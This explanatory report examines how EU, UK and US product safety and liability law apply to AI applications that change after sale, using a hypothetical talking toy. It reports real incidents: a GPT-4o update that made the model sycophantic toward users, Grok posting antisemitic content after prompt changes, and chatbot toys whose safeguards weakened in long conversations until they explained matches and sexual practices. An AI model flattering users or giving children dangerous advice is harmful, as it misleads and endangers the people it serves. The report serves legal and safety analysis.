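# Product safety for AI applications that change after release

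## What does product safety law assume about a product?

Product safety law requires businesses to supply only goods that are acceptably safe to use. Public authorities enforce it and can order dangerous goods off the market. Legislators wrote most of it for manufactured objects, such as kettles and pushchairs, that are finished when they leave the factory. Many products now contain artificial intelligence (AI), software that recognises speech, holds a conversation or makes decisions, usually because engineers trained it on data instead of writing out its rules. The provider, the company that develops such a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, can keep changing it over the internet long after the sale. The system may also learn from its users or gain new functions. A safety assessment that was correct at release can therefore become wrong, even though the object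 in the customer's home looks the same.

### The duty to sell only safe products

The central rule of product safety law is that businesses may supply "only safe products". That wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which governs consumer goods with exceptions such as food and medicines. The UK's General Product Safety Regulations 2005 impose an equivalent duty.

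A safe product may still carry some risk. The EU definition allows the minimum risks that go with the product's use, provided that they are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for health and safety. Kitchen knives meet this definition, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) cite knives as an example of goods that may need no safety instructions, because buyers know the danger. The law also does not treat a product as dangerous just because a competitor sells a safer one.

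In product safety law, a hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a hot surface, and risk combines the probability that the hazard will cause harm with the severity of that harm. An air fryer may therefore be unsafe because its handle often causes mild burns, or because its wiring very occasionally starts a fire.

A manufacturer has to plan for any reasonably foreseeable use of its product, including predictable misuse, as well as the use it intended. *Guidance use conditions in standards* (2021), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, explains intended use as use that follows the manufacturer's information. The European Commission's guidelines mention a bar of soap that looks like a cupcake, which someone might bite, and a detergent with cartoon characters on the packaging. Both manufacturers have to plan for a child putting the product in their mouth, even though neither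 intends it.

These duties centre on the moment a product is first supplied for sale or use, which lawyers call placing on the market. Before then, the maker must analyse the risks and write technical documentation that describes the product and, where appropriate, each risk and its remedy. The maker must keep this documentation up to date and hold it for ten years.

A duty to make a product "safe" is too general for an engineer to design to, so technical standards supply the detail. *Product safety* (2025), the UK government's guide for its own policy makers, describes how legislators in both the EU and the UK set the essential requirements and standards bodies work out the technical solutions. A maker who follows a recognised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the product is safe with respect to the risks the standard covers. They can still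 act on evidence of danger. Standards are voluntary. According to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guide, a maker who uses its own specifications instead must explain in more detail how the product complies.

This arrangement works less well for a new technology. Where no recognised standard or national rule exists, the maker has to argue that the product is safe using less specific criteria, such as the state of the art, industry codes and what consumers can reasonably expect. The Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services' *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021), written for the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards, found that most product standards did not yet take AI into account.

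Once goods are on sale, market surveillance authorities check them. In the UK these include the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the national product regulator, and local trading standards services. If a product proves dangerous, a withdrawal stops units in the supply chain from reaching buyers, and a recall brings back units that buyers already have. Makers also have continuing duties, which in the EU include investigating complaints, keeping a register of them and reporting any accident that kills someone or seriously affects their health. Most of these measures follow a complaint or an injury, so they suit a faulty heating element better than a fault that its victims do not notice.

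### Self-declaration, outside certification and prior authorisation

Conformity assessment is the check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets the legal safety requirements. A European Union decision lists the procedures legislators choose from when they write the law for a type of product, and the UK inherited the same list. The choice depends mainly on how risky the product is. People often call all these checks "approval", although they differ greatly in who decides and when.

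An air fryer goes on sale by self-declaration. Its maker assesses it, compiles the documentation, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, by which a manufacturer states that a product meets EU rules. No central EU body grants permission to use the mark, according to the European Union's *CE marking* guide, although shoppers may take it for an official permit. An authority may ask for the air fryer's documentation later, but no official needs to have read it before the first sale. Goods outside the marking rules, such as most furniture, must not carry the mark, but the general duty of safety still applies to them.

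For some products, typically riskier ones such as many medical devices and certain machines, the law requires the maker to pay for certification by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess that kind of product. The body's four-digit number then appears beside the CE mark. A notified body can block a product by refusing a certificate, but it assesses only whether the product meets the legal requirements, not whether society needs it. The maker remains responsible for compliance. Some organisations also sell "voluntary certificates", sometimes without testing anything, but these have no legal force for CE marking.

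Medicines need prior authorisation, which means that a public authority examines the evidence, weighs the benefit to patients against the risk, and decides whether anyone may sell the drug. The preamble to the European Union's 2023 regulation refers to this assessment before sale in explaining why medicines fall outside the general regime. When evidence is limited, a doubtful medicine stays off the market while its developer gathers data, whereas a doubtful consumer product such as an air fryer stays on sale while the regulator gathers data.

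### Safety law and liability law

A product can be recalled without having injured anyone. In 2019 Icelandic authorities identified a children's smartwatch whose app exchanged unencrypted data with its server, so a stranger could have found out where a child was. The watch was recalled even though it posed no direct physical danger. The Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services uses the case to show how a security weakness can become a safety matter.

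Liability law, unlike safety law, makes someone pay compensation after harm has occurred. In the UK the main statute is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented an EU directive that the EU has since decided to replace. The Act covers death, personal injury and damage to property, and the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The prospect of paying compensation gives makers a reason to be careful, so the two bodies of law support each other. But a company can break safety law without anyone having a claim for compensation, and a person harmed by a product may be unable to prove their case.

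### Five assumptions

Product safety law rests on several assumptions about products that no statute spells out. The most important is that a product stays as it was when sold. The CE mark concerns a product's compliance when it is placed on the market, and most checks happen before then. The law makes some allowance for change. Makers must update their documentation, and the European Union's 2023 regulation requires anyone assessing a product to consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant. But the maker's main assessment is still due before the sale, so the maker has to predict how the product will change.

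Product safety law also assumes that one unit resembles the next, so a laboratory can test a few air fryers and draw a conclusion about half a million. Makers prepare technical documentation for each model rather than each unit, and the European Commission requires separate documentation only where units differ in ways that may affect safety.

A third assumption is that the maker knows what the product is for. The Commission's template for the documentation calls for a description of each potential risk and the measures against it. That works if somebody can list the product's uses. For example, people use an air fryer to cook food, and its misuses are fairly easy to think of.

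Product safety law also assumes that a product has a maker who can be held responsible. EU law defines the manufacturer as whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. It requires that name and a contact address on the product or its packaging. The manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, including components from other firms.

Finally, product safety law has traditionally assumed that harm is physical and can be traced to the product. If an air fryer catches fire, an investigator can examine the remains for the cause. The assumption that harm is physical has already weakened in the EU, where the Commission's guidelines include depression, anxiety and poor sleep among the health risks that a maker must consider. The harm must still be traced to the product, which is harder to do for anxiety than for a burn.

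### The example toy

A hypothetical soft toy that talks with young children can help show how AI affects these assumptions. A company has sold 100,000 of these toys, and each has 20 conversations a day, for a total of 2 million a day. The toy contains little more than a microphone, a speaker and a wireless connection. Its replies come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, which runs on remote servers. The provider updates the model every month. The toy also keeps a memory of each child, so it can return to a favourite story or ask about the family dog.

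At this scale, rare faults occur regularly. If one conversation in a million contains advice that could injure a child, this happens about twice a day across all the toys. Whether that makes the toy unsafe depends on how harmful the advice is and how likely a child is to follow it, the same combination of severity and probability that applies to the air fryer.

The study by the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services names four characteristics that set AI products apart: mutability, data needs, autonomy and opacity. The researchers drew these from published work, interviews with 48 people and a workshop in the first half of 2021. They did not test products, so the list is best used for sorting problems. The study also concluded that existing law was adequate for many AI products of the time, partly because, according to one interviewee, most of them always produced the same output from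 a given input. That reason does not apply to the example toy, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. A toy industry representative told the researchers that much of the UK sector had given up developing connected toys and that the market was unlikely to grow, but toys built on language models have since gone on sale.

**Mutability**, the capacity to learn and change over time, challenges the assumption that a product stays as it was sold. The study reports that makers often "freeze" a model before sale so that it stops learning, but adds that later updates can still alter the product's risks. The example toy both builds up a memory and receives model updates. By June, a toy bought in January runs the same model as one bought in June, so the assessment behind the January sale describes software that neither toy uses. Ordinary software updates, which even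 a washing machine without AI can receive, raise the same difficulty, as the study recognises. With a trained model, though, an engineer cannot read the alterations and work out how its conversation will change. The toy's memory challenges a different assumption, that units are alike. After a few weeks, each of the 100,000 toys has a different history, and a laboratory's sample toy has none of those histories.

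The study's second characteristic is **data needs**, meaning that an AI system needs a large amount of good, representative data to work reliably. It performs worse for people or conditions that the data doesn't cover well. The study gives the example of a security camera that fails to identify objects in poor light because its training images included too few dark scenes, and notes that voice assistants have had trouble understanding people with speech impairments. Identical toys could therefore be safe for one child and unreliable for another whose speech the system often mishears. Data needs also make it harder to say who is responsible. An industry interviewee said that some manufacturers build ready-trained AI systems into their products without seeing the training data. If the toy company rents its language model from another firm, it is still responsible for the whole toy but may be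 unable to examine the model.

**Autonomy** means that the system decides and acts without human intervention. This mostly affects the assumption that a product has a known purpose. The toy company can write "storytelling and play" on the box, but a four-year-old may ask the toy whether the berries in the garden are good to eat, or tell it about being hurt at home, and the toy will produce a reply that no employee has chosen. An air fryer has a short list of foreseeable uses, while the toy's include nearly everything a child might say to it. The law's test still applies, but the maker can no longer go through the uses one at a time.

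**Opacity** in the study means both that consumers may not know a product uses AI and that even specialists may be unable to explain why a complex model produced a particular result. This makes harm difficult to trace. One interviewee asked what happens when a smart heating controller overheats a house while basing its decisions, at least nominally, on the customer's own behaviour. The customer would have to prove that a system modelled on their own behaviour was defective. Suppose a child becomes frightened of sleeping alone after weeks of bedtime conversations with the example toy. An investigator would need the recordings, the contents of that child's memory file and the version of the model that was running at the time. The provider may have replaced that model twice by the time the parents complain.

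## Which AI applications and which harms does product law cover?

The parents of the child who became frightened of sleeping alone could report the toy to a safety regulator or sue the company that sold it. Either way, the outcome depends partly on how the law defines a product, because the words that frightened the child came from software on a distant server. It also depends on how the law defines harm, because the child has no physical injury. Safety law and liability law define these terms separately, and the definitions differ between the EU, the UK and the US.

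### Consumer safety law in the EU

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988*, 2023) defines a product as "any item" that a business supplies and that consumers are meant or likely to use, whether or not they pay for it. The definition doesn't mention software or physical goods, so "item" could include a free chatbot, but this isn't clear.

Most lawyers at first thought the EU's General Product Safety Regulation covered software only as a component of a physical product, according to *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*, a note by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission took a wider view in November 2024, and its guidelines a year later stated that a product may be intangible and gave chatbots as an example. The guidelines have no legal force, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the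 regulation means. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), called the inclusion of pure software questionable given the legislative process.

The regulation's wording gives some support to both sides. It requires a maker to consider "non-embedded items" that change how a product works, which is a natural description of downloaded software. But its rules on labelling and recalls suit a kettle better than a chatbot, which has no packaging and can't be sent back. The regulation also excludes services, and a chatbot that runs on the provider's servers looks much like a service. The Commission does apply the regulation to products that people use as part of a service, but its examples are all physical: rented bikes, fitness machines, cosmetics and tattoo inks. The wider reading is therefore plausible, but providers and regulators can't be sure that a court would accept it.

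The European Union regulation is clearer on psychological harm. Its binding articles refer only to "health and safety", but its preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles, cites the World Health Organization's definition of health as physical, mental and social well-being. The preamble also states that makers of connected products should consider the risk to mental health, especially children's. An authority that acted against a toy for causing anxiety could rely on the preamble, but it would still need evidence that the toy posed that risk.

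Article 6 requires companies to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The company behind the example toy would therefore have to consider both how the toy talks when new and how months of stored memories might affect its replies. It would also have to consider the needs of vulnerable users and protection against hackers. Article 6 prescribes no test and no interval for repeating the assessment. Taylor Wessing understands the Commission's guidelines to mean that even low-risk products with machine learning need continuous assessment. That goes further than the article itself, but the duty to keep technical documentation up to date and a passage in the preamble about safety over a product's entire lifespan lend this reading some support.

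The regulation applies only to risks that more specific EU laws do not cover. The Commission gives the example of an electrical appliance that can learn. The EU's law on low-voltage equipment covers the risk of electric shock, and the general regulation covers risks from the learning if the low-voltage law does not.

### Toys with AI in them

Toys have their own EU law, the new Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), which covers products designed or intended for play by children under 14. It will apply to toys that reach the market from 1 August 2030, according to *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* by the testing company Bureau Veritas. Until then, makers can follow a directive from 2009. Under the new regulation, a toy must not endanger a child's health when the child uses it in a foreseeable way, and it must stay safe for as long as children can be expected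 to play with it.

The regulation sets detailed limits for lead and other substances but has no comparable rule for what a toy says to a child. Its preamble leaves the particular hazards of AI in toys to the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The general duty of safety still applies to talking toys, and the preamble says makers should assess mental-health risks from connected toys "where appropriate". The European Parliament's *Toy safety* announcement presented this assessment as part of the new protection for children, but the binding list of hazards that every safety assessment must cover ranges from chemicals to radioactivity and does not mention mental health.

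Some talking toys may need outside certification. Under the European Union toy rules, a maker can assess its own toy only if it has applied recognised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise an outside organisation, called a notified body, must examine the toy. The notified body must review its certificate at least every five years, and sooner if necessary, for example when components change. If the company's own assessment identified a psychological risk that no standard covered, this rule would seem to require an outside examination. But the preamble describes the rule more narrowly, referring to the "particular" requirements on matters such as chemicals and flammability, so a company might argue that the rule does not cover its toy's conversations. The wider interpretation would also give companies a reason to overlook psychological risks, since they would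 then avoid the examination.

### Safety law in the UK and the US

The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new product safety rules. It defines a product as "a tangible item" that results from a method of production. Under the Act, ministers can regulate software inside a toy, as part of the toy, but not a chatbot that people open in a browser. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 still set the basic safety duty in Great Britain until ministers replace them.

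Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation instead, as the UK government's guidance *EU Regulation 2023/988 on General Product Safety* explains. A company that sells the example toy in Belfast must therefore consider the toy's learning functions under Article 6, while a company that sells it in Birmingham follows regulations from 2005.

In the US, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates household goods. The law that created it defines a consumer product as an "article", or a component of one, that people use at home, at school or in recreation. The example toy qualifies, and its software is arguably a component. A chatbot without a device is much harder to fit into this definition. The law defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. A psychiatric illness might meet that description, but the agency usually deals with physical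 hazards such as fire and choking.

### The EU's new liability rules

EU liability law addresses more directly which AI applications and which harms are covered. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A toy placed on the market on or before that date remains under the old rules. Many guides give the date as 9 December because the original text did, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected it.

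The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes a manufacturer liable without proof that it was careless. According to the preamble, software counts as a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A free chatbot can also count as a product, for example if the provider collects personal data in exchange and uses it for more than improving the software. Open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

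The directive also counts a digital service as a component of a product if the product cannot perform one of its functions without the service and the manufacturer controls the service. The preamble gives voice assistants as an example. The language model behind the example toy is therefore legally a component of the toy, even though it runs in a data centre.

Information, however, is not a product under the directive, whose preamble gives media files and e-books as examples. This exclusion follows *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), in which the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A chatbot provider might argue that a harmful reply is also information. The injured person would answer that the defect is in the software that composed the reply.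 The injured person's argument seems stronger, because the preamble also states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. But the directive does not expressly settle the question, so courts will have to decide it.

Victims can claim compensation under the directive for "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, the damage must affect the victim's general state of health and could require therapy or medical treatment. The child with the talking toy might have a claim for a diagnosed anxiety disorder, but would not have one for a few nights of poor sleep. Discrimination and invasion of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim under the directive, although other laws may cover them.

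#### Defects that appear after the sale

A product is defective under the European Union directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after the sale affects the product. As in safety law, they must allow for foreseeable misuse by children, and a list of warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so the example toy's provider can improve its model every month without admitting that last month's model was unsafe.

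Manufacturers have traditionally avoided liability if they could show that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive keeps this defence, except where the defect comes from software, updates or connected services within the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to send updates, so it can last for years. Suppose the toy company released a safe model in January, and its March update caused the toy to explain how to light matches. The company could not defend itself by proving that the January model would not have done this. *Product Risks Today* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, describes this change as the end of the "factory gate principle" for digital products.

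A company still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after the sale, knowledge that becomes available during that period also counts. Research published while the toy was in use could therefore weaken the company's defence.

#### Help with proof

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which for an AI product might include test reports and information about its training data. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused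 the damage. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

The second of these presumptions connects liability law to safety law. The preamble names the General Product Safety Regulation as a source of mandatory safety requirements. If that regulation covers chatbots, which is disputed, a court will presume that a chatbot was defective once the person seeking compensation shows that it breached the regulation. Freshfields doubts that every breach of a legal duty should create this presumption. A failure to keep proper records, for instance, does not necessarily make a product unsafe.

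Another presumption, meant for technically complex cases, applies when proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult. The person then need only show that the defect or link is likely. Under the preamble, a person making a claim about an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to show that proof is difficult. The parents of an anxious child would still need to show that the toy was a likely cause, when the child might also have changed schools or watched a frightening film. Freshfields calls the presumption a reversal of the burden of proof in practice, which therefore seems too strong.

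### The Law Commission's proposals for the UK

In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs liability for defective products. *Clues emerge as to how UK product liability law might be reformed*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that the Act applies to physical products. Software that people download or use online therefore probably falls outside it. The Act can cover psychological harm, since its definition of personal injury includes impairment of a person's mental condition.

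The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, is considering how to change the Act. *Product Liability*, the review's terms of reference, describes the Act as "no longer fit for purpose". It notes that AI's opacity can make a defect hard to prove, that people may not know how much safety to expect from a system that adapts, and that courts currently judge a product as it was when supplied. If the example toy was safe in January and an update made it dangerous in June, the family might have no claim under the Act.

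The Law Commission published its proposals on 8 October 2026, in a consultation also called *Product liability*. It would treat software and AI systems as products, however the supplier delivers them. It would also include the design features of social media and other online platforms, which the EU directive does not mention separately. Courts could presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, and psychiatric harm would have a new compensation framework. The long-stop period, the fixed time after which nobody can claim, would restart if the producer substantially modified the product. It would rise from 10 to 25 years for latent harm.

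The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. The government would then have to decide whether to put them to Parliament, so for some time a family in Dublin will have a clearer claim over a defective chatbot than a family in London.

UK law offers other routes, including suing a company for negligence. The injured person then has to show that the company's carelessness caused the harm, whereas the 1987 Act was designed to make proof of fault unnecessary. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, a report by the technology law society SCL, describes a draft legal statement on how existing law applies to AI, including the rules on false statements and on professionals who use AI.

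### Chatbots in the US courts

Product liability law in the US is mostly state law, and judges have had to apply old rules to chatbots case by case. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with its chatbots.

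In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. In her view, the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive, but a trial judge's early ruling does not bind them.

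The distinction between design and expression resembles the EU's distinction between software and information, and it will often be hard to apply. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. But if a chatbot encourages a child to keep a secret from their parents, the harm comes from its words, and its tendency to produce such words comes from how the company trained it.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for different age groups. A claim that a company misled its customers can succeed even if a court decides that ChatGPT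 is a service rather than a product.

Members of Congress have proposed national rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by them bring product liability claims in federal court. The GUARD Act, introduced the following month, would bar companies from offering AI companion chatbots to minors.

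### Tests of AI toys

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US consumer group PIRG bought four toys with built-in chatbots to test what they tell children. One could not stay connected to the internet long enough for a full test. The toys mostly refused or deflected dangerous questions in short exchanges, but their safeguards weakened in conversations that lasted between ten minutes and an hour. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. It explained how to light a match, said where to find knives and pills, and discussed sexual practices in detail.

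FoloToy took the bear off sale after the report appeared, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. The bear was back on sale within weeks. The quickest sanction came from OpenAI, a supplier enforcing its own terms of use, which no safety law required it to do.

PIRG tested only a few toys, and adults asked the questions. The results show that the hazard exists, but not how often children would encounter it at home or whether any child was harmed. They also show that a talking toy can create physical danger through its advice. If a toy taught a child to use matches and the child then started a kitchen fire, the toy would be unsafe even under a narrow definition of health. Sexual conversation is a harder case because it raises the question of psychological harm.

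In November 2026, UK MPs and peers signed a letter calling for a ban on AI toys. Ministers could probably restrict such toys under the 2025 Act, because a toy is a tangible item. That power would not cover a children's chatbot on a tablet.

### A toy and a browser

Suppose the toy company also put its chatbot on a website, with the same language model, character and memory of each child. The table shows how the main laws would treat the toy and the website in December 2026.

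| Law | Chatbot in the toy | Same chatbot in a browser |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Covers risks that toy law leaves out | Covered according to the European Commission, but lawyers disagree |
| EU toy safety law | Covered | Probably outside |
| UK Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 | Within ministers' powers | Outside ministers' powers |
| US consumer product safety law | Covered, with software arguably a component | Probably outside |
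| EU Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 | Covered, with the remote model as a component | Covered as software |
| UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Toy covered, remote model less certain | Probably outside |

The difference arises mainly because legislators defined the scope of product law around physical objects. An importer, a label and a place on a shelf help an authority find and remove an object. A website has none of these, and lawyers have usually regarded what it offers as a service or as information. The EU's current toy directive lists computer games among the products that are not toys.

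One reason to close the gap is that a four-year-old faces the same danger whether a toy or a website says the berries in the garden are good to eat. The gap also lets companies avoid regulation. In Great Britain, the company could sell a silent teddy bear and move the conversation to a website, which rules made under the 2025 Act could not cover. Harry Lambert, a barrister at Outer Temple Chambers, argued in the New Law Journal that social media platforms are engineered environments with foreseeable risks, especially to children, and that courts should treat them like other potentially dangerous products. The argument applies at least as well to chatbots, because a chatbot's provider also supplies the system that writes the words, whereas most posts on social media come from other users.

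Opponents can reply that a safety regulator with power over every chatbot would have to judge conversation, including political argument and fiction. Compliance would also cost money, and a small software developer may have no experience of technical documentation or notified bodies. Katie Hancock of Pinsent Masons warned that aligning UK liability law with the EU's might not promote growth, even if it made trade easier. The Law Commission must also consider innovation in its review. It is still uncertain how often chatbots cause psychological harm, so legislators may be reluctant to design a regime around it.

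These objections are weaker against liability law. A court considers one injury at a time, and a developer whose product harms nobody pays no compensation, though it may pay more for insurance. The EU has already extended product liability to software, and the Law Commission's proposals would move the UK in the same direction.

The objections are stronger for safety law, because its duties apply to every provider before anyone is hurt. But they are objections to regulating all chatbots, and they do not justify treating tangible and intangible products differently. A toy deserves stricter rules than a general chatbot mainly because its maker invites young children to trust it, and so does the maker of a website that offers the same character to the same children. Legislators could therefore base the stricter duties on the intended and likely users, as toy law already does for physical products.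 If a ban covered only toys, some of the children it was meant to protect would probably talk to the same character on a tablet instead.

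## How does an AI application's behaviour change after release?

An AI application's behaviour can change because its provider alters it, the world around it changes, or it adapts to its user. Another company may also modify it or give it new tools, and other AI systems may influence it. Engineers call any such change in behaviour or performance "drift", whatever the cause. The cause matters for safety because it affects who can notice a problem and who can fix it.

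### The provider changes the model or its instructions

A chatbot combines a language model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider that the model receives along with each user's message. The provider usually also adds filters that block some requests or replies. Changing any of these can alter what users see. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out that a provider can make such changes without announcing them, renaming the model, or repeating its safety tests.

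On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The update had passed the company's tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several criteria and adjusting the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

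OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behaviour gave generally good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. This trial had the same weakness as the training, because models that flatter people tend to do well when measured by their approval. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

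By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use of the update that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

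Changing a model's written instructions is quicker than retraining it, and the effects can be just as large. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late the previous evening had accidentally restored discarded instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore tended to add more hate speech to threads that already contained it. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

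NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to a different instruction, which xAI had added to the system prompt the weekend before. It told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. xAI removed that line on the day of the posts. Both instructions may have contributed, but only xAI could find out, by running Grok with each instruction removed in turn, and its statement describes experiments of this sort. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) noted that the weekend instruction was in a prompt that xAI made public. The discarded instructions came from elsewhere in the software, so someone who read only the public prompt might have missed them.

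xAI changed Grok's instructions again on 11 July. On 15 July it brought back an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. An assessment of Grok from the start of that month would have been out of date several times over by the end of it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt caused trouble on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

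### How common are unannounced changes?

GPT-4o and Grok made the news because their behaviour was conspicuous. To find less obvious changes, researchers ask a model the same questions at different times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, since half the numbers were prime. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 50% to 76%. The researchers had asked both models to reason step by step, but in June GPT-4 mostly gave only an answer, and its average reply fell from 638 characters to four.

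Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay written in response, argued that only its behaviour had changed. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so the essay repeated the test with 500 numbers that were not prime. It found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, which suggests that neither could tell whether a number was prime. The paper's programming test counted an answer as a failure if it contained anything besides runnable code. The June version added other text, so its score fell whether or not its code worked.

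Chen and colleagues later included composite numbers, which produced the figures of 84% and 51%. This only partly meets the objection, because most composite numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and are easy to spot, whereas the numbers used in the essay had no small factors. The results are therefore better evidence that GPT-4 had changed its way of answering than that it had lost mathematical ability. For a company that builds products on a model, though, a change in behaviour can be just as serious, a point conceded in the essay. If the example toy's model stopped following the instruction to keep bedtime stories calm, parents would not be reassured that it could still tell a calm one.

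More recent work has measured behaviour more closely related to safety. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied 20-turn conversations in which a second AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested GPT-5 in early October 2025 through its API, the connection by which other software uses a model, and compared the results with a similar test from mid-August. In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and support for delusions outweighed helpful behaviour such as disagreement by about ten to one. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API had not changed.

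This comparison used an AI model for scoring and covered only 14 opening messages. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a difference in the test procedure is an unlikely explanation. The researchers used the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which is an alias that the provider can attach to a newer version at any time. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used one such alias for ten successive releases over nineteen months.

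Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes on a larger scale. They monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which companies offer particular models, every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers counted only shifts far outside the normal range. They identified 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected models whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are free to download, although users might expect such models to be especially stable. They found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

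This method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in the probabilities doesn't mean a model has become more dangerous. But it costs only about 14 cents per endpoint per year, which makes it a practical way to signal when a fuller test is needed. When the researchers asked four companies about suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

### The world changes while the model stays the same

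A model can become less reliable even if nobody alters it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In data drift, the inputs a system receives change over time. In concept drift, the inputs may be the same, but the right response to them has changed.

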